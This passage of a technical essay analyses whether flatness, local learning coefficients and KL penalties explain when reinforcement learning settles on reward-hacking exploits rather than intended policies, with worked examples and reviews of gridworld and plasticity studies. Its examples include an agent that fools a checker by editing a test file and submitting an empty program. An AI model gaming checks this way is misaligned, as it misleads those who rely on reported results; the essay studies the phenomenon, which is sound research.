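Those constants can still be enormous in a large network. In the earlier example, one basin is 1% wider than another in each of 31 million directions, which adds about 308,000 to the difference in free energy. The LLC difference in the table's second row adds only about 3,300 at n*. A reward gap of 0.05 would take roughly 6 million trajectories to offset the difference in width, so a sharp exploit could stay improbable for much longer than its LLC suggests. The higher reward still eventually outweighs the difference in width, because the reward term keeps growing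 with the number of trajectories.

The prior also affects these constants, and Elliott and colleagues point out that changing it can delay a jump or remove it. This matters for language models because reinforcement learning starts from an already trained model, which makes some policies far easier to reach than others.

The formula's result also depends on the units of reward. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (2024) gives a version with an inverse temperature, a number that sets how strongly the posterior responds to loss. The penalty for complexity is the LLC divided by this number. In ordinary statistics, the probabilities give this number a natural value of 1, but rewards have no natural unit. If a developer scored the same task from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a gap of 0.05 would become 0.5, and n* would drop from 67,000 to 5,100. Yet training might hardly change, because Adam,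 which Elliott and colleagues used in their experiment, takes almost the same steps when every gradient is multiplied by a constant. The formula therefore can't convert a reward gap into a number of training trajectories until someone works out what temperature corresponds to a given training method.

### The gridworld test

Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training moves from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones, as the theory predicts. Their environment was a 13 by 13 grid with walls around the edge, leaving 11 by 11 open cells. A mouse moved one cell at a time and earned a reward for reaching cheese. The reward was 1, discounted by a factor of 0.98 for each step after the first, so shorter routes earned more. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

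The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient update, without subtracting a baseline. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

To estimate the LLC, they started from a trained network and repeatedly updated its weights, adding random noise while pulling the weights towards lower regret and back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in regret over these updates, multiplied by a constant. They did this for 25 models trained from different random seeds.

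| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if a shortest route allows it | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Training stayed in each phase for a while and then moved quickly to the next. At each move, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose just as abruptly, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call opposing staircases. They also checked whether the LLC estimate was just regret on another scale. In the 23 runs that passed through all three phases, the two were not linearly related (p ≈ 0.0001).

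The result inside phase 3 is perhaps more relevant to flatness. The policy and its regret hardly changed there, but the estimated LLC fell gradually in every run. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training led to simpler ways of representing the same policy. If so, policy-gradient training moved towards a more degenerate region when the reward was nearly tied. A more mundane possibility is that the estimate fell because small changes to the weights affect behaviour less as the action probabilities get closer to 0 and 1.

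The timing of the phases is less kind to the theory. Elliott and colleagues trained further models with different discounts and different shares of episodes with randomly placed cheese, and fitted the number of training steps before the move from phase 1 to phase 2:

steps ≈ −180 + 688 × share of random placements + 15.1 / (1 − discount)

The fit is very close. A stronger discount penalizes detours more, which widens the difference in regret between the phases. The theory therefore predicts an earlier move out of phase 1, and the fitted equation shows one. Elliott and colleagues also note that a larger share of random placements gives the mouse more reason to leave phase 1. That should make the move earlier too, but in the fitted equation, raising the share from 0.4 to 0.7 delays it by about 206 steps. This is consistent with the theory only if the difference in LLC also rose with the share.

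The absolute numbers are further off. The LLC difference between phases 1 and 2 is about 98. In roughly one episode in six, the cheese is at a random place up and to the left of the mouse, where the phase 2 policy always reaches it and the phase 1 policy often walks past, so the difference in regret must be well above 0.01. Even at 0.01, the formula gives an n* of about 114,000 trajectories. Training used 9,600 trajectories per step and passed that number after 12 steps, but the fitted equation puts the switch between phases at about 990 steps. Elliott and colleagues suggest counting n as the trajectories seen so far, but say the exact relationship is unknown. The experiment supports the theory's ranking of policies, but not the use of n* to predict when training will switch between them.

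The gridworld also contains no reward hacking. The agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which is what the designer wants, so the intended policy earns the highest return. The phase 2 policy shows goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that resembles the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. This policy earns less than the intended one, whereas the exploits that matter most here earn more. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with a hackable reward and measured the LLCs before and after the switch.

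### Conditions that an intended policy may not meet

Elliott and colleagues' theorem assumes that no trajectory the policy could produce earns more than the best expected return from its starting point. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails if chance affects the return. For example, if the best available action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the best expected return is 0.5, but a lucky trajectory earns 1. A language model that writes one answer for a fixed checker probably comes close to satisfying the assumption, while an agent that browses changing web pages may not.

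The theorem also requires the random error in the estimated regret to shrink as the regret approaches a local minimum. This condition matters more for reward hacking, because if the exploit has the highest proxy return, the intended policy is at best a local optimum. The condition follows from the previous assumption at a global optimum, but has to be checked at other local optima.

Some intended policies fail the check. Suppose honest programs earn 0.8 and the exploit earns 1, and the policy can write each honest program with either a loop or recursion. Shifting probability from one style to the other leaves the true regret at 0.2. But suppose the sampling policy uses each style half the time, and a sample of 100 programs happens to contain 52 with loops and 48 with recursion. The estimated regret is then 0.2 for an even mix and 0.206 for a policy that writes loops 90% of the time. When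 multiplied by n, errors like this typically grow with the square root of n, so they soon exceed the LLC term, which grows only with log n.

The exchange rate still holds if the exact regret is used instead of the estimated regret. Elliott and colleagues note that this version applies at every local minimum, and their LLC estimates are aimed at it. However, n then stands for how strongly the posterior responds to regret, no longer for an amount of data.

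Even this version requires the intended policy to be a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the weights raises the proxy return. Many intended policies won't be. A language model gives every possible response some probability, including responses that exploit the checker. If a small change to the weights makes those responses slightly more likely without reducing reward elsewhere, it raises the proxy return and moves the policy towards the exploit.

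The slope along such a path can be very small. If the model produces the exploit once in a million responses, a batch of 1,000 responses has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Training might stay near the intended policy for a long time because the model rarely samples the exploit. This would look like a policy in a stable basin, but the delay would not be evidence about the width of the region around the intended policy.

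The LLC has no established meaning at a point like this. Levine explains that if the loss decreases in some direction, the volume of nearby weights that do about as well or better doesn't shrink to zero. He lists finding a suitable replacement as an open problem, starting with plateaus in simple linear networks. The gridworld plateaus might also be of this kind, since ordinary training moved off them.

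The largest gap is between the posterior and gradient descent. A region's weight in the posterior is its total probability, wherever the region is, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and can only settle in a region it reaches. Levine describes the relationship between the two as unsolved, as do Elliott and colleagues.

### When rewards do tie

Some reinforcement learning problems do produce ties in reward, and the classifier argument is more likely to hold for them. The clearest case is a pass/fail reward, where a program that solves the task and a program that fools the tests both earn 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when several responses pass, infinitely many policies reach the maximum expected reward, so the reward alone doesn't favor any of them. For example, a policy that always gives the same passing answer scores as well as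 one that spreads its probability over all the passing answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also proves this.

An honest policy that ties with the exploit on one prompt ties overall only if it passes on every prompt where the exploit passes. If it passes on 99% of them and the exploit always passes, the reward gap is 0.01. An LLC advantage of 300 would then put n* at about 386,000 trajectories. On this account, flatness matters most on tasks the model can already do honestly, where cheating also adds the least reward.

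If the model already passes every time, so that every response earns 1, and the baseline is the group's average, then every reward equals the baseline and the weights don't change unless other terms in the objective move them. Without such terms, training would leave either an honest policy or an exploit policy as it was, regardless of which was flatter.

Before that point, policy gradients can favor one of two equally rewarded answers for reasons unrelated to basins. Suppose a policy has three possible responses, each with its own adjustable score. It gives the honest answer with probability 0.6, an exploit with probability 0.2 and a failing answer with probability 0.2. The first two pass and earn a reward of 1, and the failing answer earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both passing answers are 0.2 above the baseline. The expected update to each score is the response's probability times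 its difference from the baseline, which is 0.12 for the honest answer and 0.04 for the exploit. In this example, whichever passing answer starts out more probable pulls further ahead, even though both earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces collapse onto a single outcome to the expected-return objective itself.

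When two policies earn the same reward, a simplicity bias can also favor the wrong one. In the gridworld, if the cheese is always in the corner during training, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese earn the same reward. Earlier work cited by Elliott and colleagues found that networks trained this way learned to head for the corner, even when the cheese was somewhere else. In Elliott and colleagues' main runs, that policy also had the lower estimated LLC, although this doesn't prove that the lower LLC is why networks learned it. When they estimated LLCs on corner-only episodes, the results varied much more between runs.

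It is hard to say in general what decides such cases. Levine describes a one-dimensional version, in which an agent trained with a coin always at the right-hand end can learn either "move right" or "go to the coin". Which one a linear policy learns depends on how the input is encoded. For finite networks with as few as two hidden units, nobody has a formula for the probability of learning each.

### The KL penalty as a counterweight

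The free energy formula sets the reward against the geometry of parameter space. A KL penalty sets it against distance from the reference model, which is usually the model that training started from. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the policy that best balances the two:

best probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / penalty strength)

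Dividing the result for an exploit response by the result for an intended one gives

exploit odds = prior odds × exp(reward gap / penalty strength)

where the prior odds are the odds under the reference model. The table shows the exploit odds when the reference model produces one exploit for every 10,000 intended responses.

| Penalty strength | Odds with a reward gap of 0.2 | Odds with a reward gap of 1 |
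|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00012 | 0.00027 |
| 0.2 | 0.00027 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.00074 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0055 | 48,500 |

With a gap of 1 and a strength of 0.1, the exploit is about twice as likely as the intended response, despite starting out 10,000 times rarer. Halving the strength makes the exploit almost certain. With a gap of zero, the odds stay at 1 in 10,000 whatever the strength.

This calculation does not include flatness. The formula describes the best distribution over responses, not the weights that produce it, so a sharp exploit and a flat one have the same odds if they started with the same probability. An exploit's rarity in the reference model keeps its probability down. Without any assumption about the shape of the basin, the formula is also consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that GRPO sometimes produced nonsense strings when the KL penalty was off or very small.

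An exploit's rarity under the reference model is weak protection on hard tasks, because honest solutions can be rarer still. Suppose the reference model exploits the checker once in 10,000 attempts but solves the problem honestly only once in a billion. The prior odds are 100,000 to 1 in favour of the exploit. Dymetman shows that with a pass/fail reward, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its passing responses as the penalty strength approaches zero. In this example, nearly all of those responses would be exploits.

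At least in theory, the penalty does prevent exploits from taking over completely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies training with checkers that make mistakes, and finds that the share of bad responses goes to either zero or one without a penalty, but settles somewhere in between with any positive penalty. This fits the odds formula, since a finite gap divided by a positive strength always gives finite odds. But as the table shows, almost every response can still be an exploit.

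All these results describe ideal policies, which a real network may not be able to represent. Dymetman argues that when it can't, a weak penalty tends to push training towards a few high-scoring responses. His toy example has five responses, three of which pass. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and stays close to the reference model's mix of passing answers. Another passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With a penalty strength below about 0.064, the second policy scores better because its gain of five percentage points in the pass rate outweighs its large loss of variety.

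## What happens to the landscape when the policy generates its own data?

A classifier's training set fixes its loss landscape before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own examples, which change as it learns. Researchers call this non-stationarity, but they also use the word for changes in the training objective itself.

The objective changes when developers retrain a reward model on new human comparisons, reset the reference model in the KL penalty, or switch to harder prompts during training. It also changes in methods that train a value network, a second network that predicts future reward, because these methods compute the value network's training targets partly from its own predictions. If the task and the reward function stay the same, only the data the policy generates change.

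### The data change but the return doesn't

Elliott and colleagues treat the return as a function of the weights alone. The weights determine how likely each trajectory is, so every setting of the weights has one return, whatever data training has collected. This makes a basin in the return as well defined as a basin in a classifier's loss, so the argument about flat minima doesn't fail just because the policy generates its own data.

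The basin is harder to measure when the policy generates its own data. To find a classifier's loss at neighbouring weights, researchers can run the same examples through the neighbouring network. A neighbouring policy would give different responses, so responses from the original policy don't represent it. Researchers have to sample again from the neighbour or reweight the old samples, as Elliott and colleagues do. Ordinary training code often does neither, because training only requires the slope at the current weights, so curvature measured with that code can be wrong.

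### Two different curvatures

For a single prompt, the return is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible responses y, where π(y) is the probability of a response and R(y) is its reward. The gradient of log π(y) is called the score of the response. The gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the score, so differentiating the return once gives the average of reward times score, which is the policy gradient. Differentiating again produces two terms, because both π(y) and the score depend on the weights:

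Hessian of return = average of R × (score × scoreᵀ + Hessian of log π)

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. The term score × scoreᵀ is the matrix of products of the score's components. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the same steps for whole trajectories, and *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses the result to reduce noise in policy gradients.

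Training code usually works with a different function. It stores the sampled responses with their advantages A, where an advantage is the reward minus the baseline, and minimises

logged loss = −average of A × log π(y) over the stored responses

At the weights that produced the samples, the slope of this loss matches the slope of the return, apart from the sign and sampling error. But the stored responses stay fixed when the weights change, so differentiating the loss twice gives only −A × Hessian of log π. This leaves out the score × scoreᵀ term, which appears in the Hessian of the return because changing the weights changes how often the policy gives each response.

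*Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the curvature of the logged policy-gradient loss as the curvature of the log-probability multiplied by the advantage. An optimiser can use this quantity because it is minimising the logged loss. But a researcher who applies a standard sharpness tool to the training loss will get the same quantity, which is not the curvature of the return.

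The logged curvature also depends on the baseline. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of (score × scoreᵀ + Hessian of log π) is zero, and subtracting a constant baseline from the rewards leaves the curvature of the return unchanged. The curvature of the logged loss includes only the Hessian term, which doesn't average to zero on its own, so this curvature changes with the baseline. Developers choose the baseline to reduce noise, so it shouldn't affect whether a policy counts as flat.

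*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier work lost terms by differentiating the first-order estimator a second time. It corrects this by multiplying each reward by exp(log π − c), where c is a copy of log π that the software treats as a constant. The factor equals 1, so it leaves the estimated return unchanged, but its second derivative contains both terms. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) points out that the original version cannot use baselines to reduce the noise in second derivatives. So the correct curvature can be estimated, but this can take many more samples.

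A KL penalty adds another complication because it depends on the weights. Foerster and colleagues give a toy problem with a term of this kind, where the exact second derivative is −4 but applying the standard recipe twice gives −2. With the wrong value, Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to set its step size, would move twice as far as it should and end up as far from the optimum as it started. Foerster and colleagues' practical example is a reward for keeping the policy random, and a KL penalty has the same structure.

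### A policy with two responses

Suppose a policy has one weight θ and two possible responses. It gives an exploit with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and an honest answer the rest of the time. The exploit earns 1 and the honest answer earns 0.5, so the reward gap is 0.5 and the return is 0.5 + 0.5s. Since s changes with θ at the rate s(1 − s),

slope of return = 0.5 × s(1 − s)

curvature of return = 0.5 × s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)

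The last column of the table gives the curvature the logged loss would have without a baseline, with the sign flipped for comparison with the return.

| Exploit probability s | Return | Slope | Curvature of return | Logged curvature, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.0049 | −0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.048 | −0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 | −0.048 | −0.144 |
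| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | −0.0049 | −0.0099 |

In the first row, the logged curvature is negative, as it would be at a peak, while the return curves upwards. If the baseline is the average reward, the logged curvature is zero in every row, because the log-probabilities of both responses have the same second derivative, −s(1 − s), and the advantages average to zero. A researcher measuring the logged loss could therefore conclude that all five policies are flat.

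Even with the correct curvature, flatness doesn't distinguish an honest policy from an exploit policy. The almost purely honest policy in the first row and the almost pure exploit policy in the last row have curvatures of the same size and opposite sign. Both look flat because small changes in θ barely affect the behaviour of a nearly deterministic policy, whichever response it prefers.

The honest end is flat, but it isn't an optimum. The slope there is small and positive, so training still moves towards the exploit, though this can take a long time even without sampling noise. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the exploit's probability takes roughly 220 steps to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 2 million steps if it starts at one in a million.

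Sharpness measures based on the largest fall in return have a different bias. If θ can move by up to 2.5 in either direction, the exploit policy's return can fall by about 0.05, while the honest policy's can fall by only about 0.005 because it is already close to the minimum of 0.5. This makes the exploit ten times sharper and gives apparent support to premise 3, but the factor of ten is specific to this example. Adding a third response with zero reward would let the honest policy's return fall further. More generally, when two policies have different returns, that difference may account for part of any difference in how far their returns can fall.

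### Responses with many steps

PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. If the whole response counts as one action, this ratio works like Foerster and colleagues' factor, and the objective has the right curvature at the old weights. But language models produce responses token by token, and PPO normally uses a separate ratio for each token.

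The score of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores. Multiplying that sum by itself gives the product of each token's score with itself, plus the products for every pair of different tokens. An objective that adds up separate ratios for the tokens contains only the products of each token's score with itself. *Convergence Analysis of the Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) writes out the per-step terms, weighting each by the reward expected from that step onwards.

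The omitted products matter when an exploit needs several steps. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 only if it first edits a test file and then submits an empty program, and a separate weight controls the probability of each action. If both probabilities are 0.1, the return has a curvature of 0.0153 in the direction that raises both. The per-step objective gives 0.0072, less than half as much, because it leaves out the gain from making both actions more likely at once.

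When both probabilities are 0.99, the omitted term is about 1% of the size of the others. *Quasi-Newton Iteration in Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2022) reports a similar result for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. The exact Hessian for these policies includes a term for how actions change the next state, and this term is hard to calculate from data. An approximation that omits it still converges to the exact Hessian at the optimal policy. With a hackable reward, the optimal policy may be the exploit. A per-step measurement could then be accurate for the exploit policy but wrong for the intended one, which would bias any comparison between them.

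### When the objective moves

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl et al., 2020) describes three sources of non-stationarity. As a policy improves, it reaches new states and its true future rewards change, and the value network learns from targets that depend on its own changing estimates. All three change the value network's loss landscape, because they change its inputs or its training targets, but they don't change the return as a function of the policy's weights.

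Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023), in *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the curvature of that landscape, starting from a finding about classifiers. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss diverges if the curvature exceeds a limit set by the step size η. Without momentum, the limit is 2/η, or 200 when η is 0.01. In full-batch classifier training, the largest curvature tends to rise to this limit and then hover around it, although with a cross-entropy loss it later falls. The step size therefore roughly caps sharpness, which gives premise 1 some support.

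Iordan and colleagues trained two kinds of value network on a simplified version of the game Breakout. DQN predicts the average future reward of each action, and C51 predicts the whole distribution of future rewards for each action. They trained each kind on fixed sets of recorded play and on data the agent collected itself.

| Value network | Largest curvature, recorded data | Largest curvature, own data |
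|---|---|---|
| DQN | Rose to the limit and hovered there | Levelled off below the limit |
| C51 | Usually stayed below the limit | Rose far above the limit |

When each agent collected its own data, the curvature stayed below the limit for DQN but rose far above it for C51. It stayed far above the limit in the C51 runs without momentum, so the cap seen in classifiers may not hold here. Updating the older copy of the network that supplies the targets changed the curvature only briefly.

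These measurements describe how well the network predicts reward, not whether the policy's return was flat. Iordan and colleagues found that instability in the loss didn't always show up in the agent's reward, and they left the link between curvature and performance for future work.

### Moving targets and the loss of plasticity

Networks trained on a changing objective often become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Most of the evidence about moving targets and curvature comes from work on this problem.

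Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, compared two copies of the same network. One followed gradient descent on a changing objective, and the other took random steps of the same length. The researchers measured curvature on a separate test loss, whose targets were random changes to the network's current outputs. The largest curvatures grew in both copies, but much faster under gradient descent. The gradient descent copy also began to show interference, meaning updates that helped on some inputs made performance on others worse.

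Lyle and colleagues trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks built from image datasets. At regular intervals, they copied each network and gave the copy 2,000 steps to fit randomly generated targets. Copies from late in training learned more slowly, though they didn't get stuck in bad minima. Large weights, inactive units, and the variety of the features or weights had all been proposed as causes, but each correlated with better plasticity (the ability to fit new targets) in some tasks and worse plasticity in others. The researchers thought changes in the loss landscape better explained the slowdown, though they couldn't reduce these changes to a single number.

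Other work associates the same problem with too little curvature. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) found that networks lost plasticity as the number of curved directions fell. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a network trained on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell two new kinds of image apart. The loss curved in many directions at the start of the 50th task, but by the 300th the curvature had nearly vanished in all but a few. The curvature collapsed before the network failed to learn.

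Their explanation uses a simplified network whose behaviour is linear in its trainable weights. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a given direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ measures how strongly that direction responds to training. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a direction with λ = 1 loses almost all its error, while one with λ = 0.01 keeps about 90%. If most directions have a tiny λ, the network can't learn a new task in the time available unless the task needs only the few directions that still respond.

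The two accounts can both be right, because the largest curvature can grow while the rest disappear. Such a network has become sharper when measured by its largest curvature, but more degenerate when measured by its number of nearly flat directions. Singular learning theory would associate this degeneracy with a simpler solution, but here the flat directions are associated with a network that can no longer learn. According to Prakash and colleagues, singular learning theory explains why networks move towards degenerate regions, and their own work studies what happens to later learning.

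Longer training can also reduce curvature without changing what the network does. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, explain that normalisation layers make parts of a network insensitive to the overall size of their weights. Multiplying those weights by c leaves the output the same but divides the gradient by c, and therefore the curvature by c². If the weights triple in size during training, the network looks nine times flatter while computing the same function. Dinh raised this problem for classifiers, and it is likely to arise in practice because ordinary training steps tend to increase the size of such weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links plasticity loss both to this growth, which shrinks the effective step size, and to changes in curvature.

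Kastner and colleagues add another cause. Weight matrices come to amplify signals strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest, so the training signal for a new task can fade before it reaches the earlier layers. When the researchers set this imbalance by hand in new networks, those with fewer strong directions took longer to fit a set of digits. Plasticity loss probably has no single cause. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that several mechanisms act independently and that fixing any one isn't always enough.

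Prakash and colleagues included one reinforcement learning task, in which a simulated ant has to keep walking as the friction of the ground changes. Ordinary training lost plasticity there too, while penalising large weights and encouraging varied features preserved it. They did not report results for language models, and they left the theory for reinforcement learning to future work. If the effect occurs in language-model policies, it could matter after developers fix a flawed checker. A policy that had learned the exploit and lost plasticity would be slow to unlearn it, so flatness would make the exploit persist.

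### The path to a solution can matter

Igl and colleagues tested whether early changes in the data leave lasting effects. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes through the data and altered the data for the first 1,000. In one version the dataset started small and grew, in another it started with wrong labels that they gradually corrected, and in a third the wrong labels also changed on every pass. All the networks then trained on the full, correct dataset for the remaining 1,500 passes. By the end, these networks fitted the training data almost as well as a network trained on correct data throughout, but they still did clearly worse on test images.

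This is a problem for the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, in which only the final loss and the starting distribution matter. These networks ended with the same training objective and nearly the same training accuracy, but their histories still affected how well they generalised. Igl and colleagues didn't measure sharpness, so we don't know whether the networks that generalised worse were in smaller basins.

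They suggest that a network reuses features it learned earlier if these are good enough for the new data. In a follow-up experiment, early features that were nearly useless for the final task did little harm, while moderately useful ones noticeably reduced test accuracy. Training a new network to copy the old one's predictions on the training images restored the lost accuracy. Periodically replacing a PPO agent with a new network trained to imitate it also helped in reinforcement learning. In one game, Climber, this improved scores on unseen levels without improving scores on the training levels.

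A policy that learned to exploit an early reward model might similarly keep some of the features behind the exploit after developers replaced that reward model, if those features still earned some reward. This is speculation, since Igl and colleagues did not study reward hacking or changing reward models.

### Can a moving minimum be flat?

One can freeze the objective at any point in training and measure the curvature around the current weights. That curvature is well defined, but it stops being a guide to how training will proceed once the objective changes again.

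Suppose the loss is (k/2)(w − m)², where w is the weight, k is the curvature and m is the position of the minimum. If the minimum suddenly moves by a distance d, the loss at its old position rises to kd²/2, which is smaller when the minimum is flatter. If the minimum instead moves steadily by v per step, gradient descent with step size η ends up following it at a distance of v/(ηk). The loss is then v²/(2η²k), which is larger when the minimum is flatter. The table uses d = 1, v = 0.01 and η = 0.1.

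| Curvature k | Loss after a sudden move | Distance behind a steadily moving minimum | Loss while following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The flatter minimum loses a tenth as much as the sharper one after the sudden move, but ten times as much while following the steady one. Low curvature therefore helps with tolerating a change, but not with keeping up with continuing change.

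In this example the minimum keeps its shape as it moves, but a new reward model or a repaired checker can remove the minimum altogether. If a repair lowers an exploit's reward from 1 to 0, a policy that always uses the exploit sees its return drop from 1 to 0 with the same weights, however wide its basin was under the old reward.

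## Does policy-gradient noise favour flat regions as minibatch noise is thought to?

Premise 1 is that training tends to end in flat regions. For classifiers, the usual explanation is noise. SGD uses only a few examples at each step, so its steps scatter around the true downhill direction. Policy-gradient steps scatter too, because they depend on which responses the policy sampled. But the two kinds of noise have different structures, and the classifier explanation applies to policy gradients only in special cases.

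### How minibatch noise can favour flat regions

Suppose a network predicts f for an example with target y, and the loss is ½(f − y)². The gradient for one example is then (f − y) × ∇f. Near a good fit, the average gradient is close to zero, which leaves

noise covariance ≈ average of (f − y)² × (∇f × ∇fᵀ)

Hessian of loss ≈ average of ∇f × ∇fᵀ

The covariance is a matrix that gives the variance of the noise in every direction. If the errors are about the same size on every example, the covariance is the Hessian multiplied by the average squared error, so the noise is strongest in the sharpest directions.

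A valley with loss ½k(v)w² illustrates why this would move the weights somewhere flatter. Here v is the position along the valley, w is the distance from its floor and k(v) is how sharply the sides curve at v. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, so without noise nothing moves v. Noise keeps moving w away from zero, which raises the loss more where k is large, so on average the gradient pushes v towards wider parts of the valley. If the noise has variance c × k and the step size η is small, the push is the same as if the loss had an extra term ηck/4.

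The noise would push towards wide valleys even if it weren't aligned with curvature, but alignment strengthens the push. If the noise had the same variance σ² everywhere, the extra term would be (ησ²/4) × log k, which still grows with k, but much more slowly.

The main doubt is that c, the average squared error, falls towards zero as the network fits its training examples, so the push fades too. Blanc and colleagues (2020) and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) avoided this problem by studying training with a fresh random error in the labels at every step, which keeps the noise from fading. They proved that training then drifts towards flatter solutions among those that fit the data. Their theorems don't cover ordinary training, where the labels stay fixed.

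Barrett and Dherin (2021) found a related effect that needs no noise, which they called implicit gradient regularisation. Gradient descent takes steps of finite length, and they showed that its path stays close to the path of perfectly smooth descent on a slightly different loss, which adds η/4 times the squared length of the gradient, where η is the learning rate. This steers training away from steep regions, though the derivation assumes small steps. The added term is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat, so it can influence which minimum training reaches but does not push training out of a sharp one.

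### Squared advantages and signed rewards

For a policy, the gradient from one sampled response is its advantage A times its score. The covariance of these gradients is

noise covariance = average of A² × (score × scoreᵀ) − mean gradient × mean gradientᵀ

A constant baseline doesn't change the Hessian of the return, so the Hessian can use advantages too:

Hessian of return = average of A × (score × scoreᵀ + Hessian of log π)

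Policy-gradient noise depends on the square of the advantage, while the Hessian depends on the signed advantage. A response that earns 0.5 less than average adds as much noise as one that earns 0.5 more, but the two enter the Hessian with opposite signs and can cancel.

For example, suppose a policy has a separate weight for each of three responses and gives them equal probability. The responses earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. With the average reward as the baseline, the noise has a variance of 0.028 in every direction that changes the policy, while the curvature of the return ranges from −0.096 to 0.096 across those directions. The noise in this case therefore does not indicate which directions are sharp.

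Policy-gradient noise matches the curvature better near an optimum. Suppose the same kind of policy nearly always gives the best response. Each rarer response then adds its probability times its shortfall in reward to the curvature, and its probability times the square of that shortfall to the noise. With a pass/fail reward, if the best response passes and the rest fail, every shortfall is 1 and the noise matches the curvature. This is the closest policy-gradient counterpart of the classifier result. The match is looser with graded rewards. For example, if two equally rare responses have shortfalls of 0.1 and 1, the second adds ten times as much to the curvature as the first, but a hundred times as much to the noise. In a real network, where responses share weights, the Hessian of log π also contributes to the curvature but not to the noise, so even pass/fail rewards don't guarantee a match.

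### Noise that disappears

The policy with two responses, an exploit that earns 1 and an honest answer that earns 0.5, shows how much noise there is at each stage. If the exploit has probability s and the baseline is b, the standard deviation of the gradient from one response is

√(s(1 − s)) × |1 − 0.5s − b|

| Exploit probability s | Mean gradient | Standard deviation, no baseline | Standard deviation, average reward as baseline | Chance that 8 responses are all alike |
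|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.049 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 92% |

Noise is low at both ends because a nearly deterministic policy nearly always gives the same response. It keeps shrinking as the policy settles on either the exploit or the honest answer. The noise is still large compared with the mean gradient. In the first row, without a baseline, the standard deviation is about 20 times the mean, so it takes around 400 responses to reduce the error in the estimate to the size of the mean.

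*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) uses a result for policies that choose among a fixed set of actions with one weight per action. For these policies, the return's curvature in any direction is at most three times the length of its gradient, so the return must be nearly flat wherever training slows because the gradient is small. Such a policy therefore has no sharp stationary points for noise to push it out of, whereas a classifier can have very high curvature at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The result doesn't cover networks with shared weights, which may have sharp stationary points.

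GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, and the group has no effect on the weights unless there is a KL penalty. When each response has a probability s = 0.01 of being an exploit, a group of eight contains no exploits 92% of the time.

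In most of the remaining groups, exactly one response is an exploit. Its advantage is about 2.65, and each honest answer's is about −0.38. With a step size of 1, a single update raises the exploit's probability from 1% to about 1.4%. These advantages would be the same if the exploit earned 0.501 instead of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward gap. The free energy formula weighs the size of that gap against the geometry, but on a prompt like this one GRPO's update depends only on which answer earned more.

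GRPO needs about 13 groups on average to sample the exploit if its probability is 1%, and about 1,250 if its probability is one in 10,000. The width of the basin around either policy does not affect these numbers.

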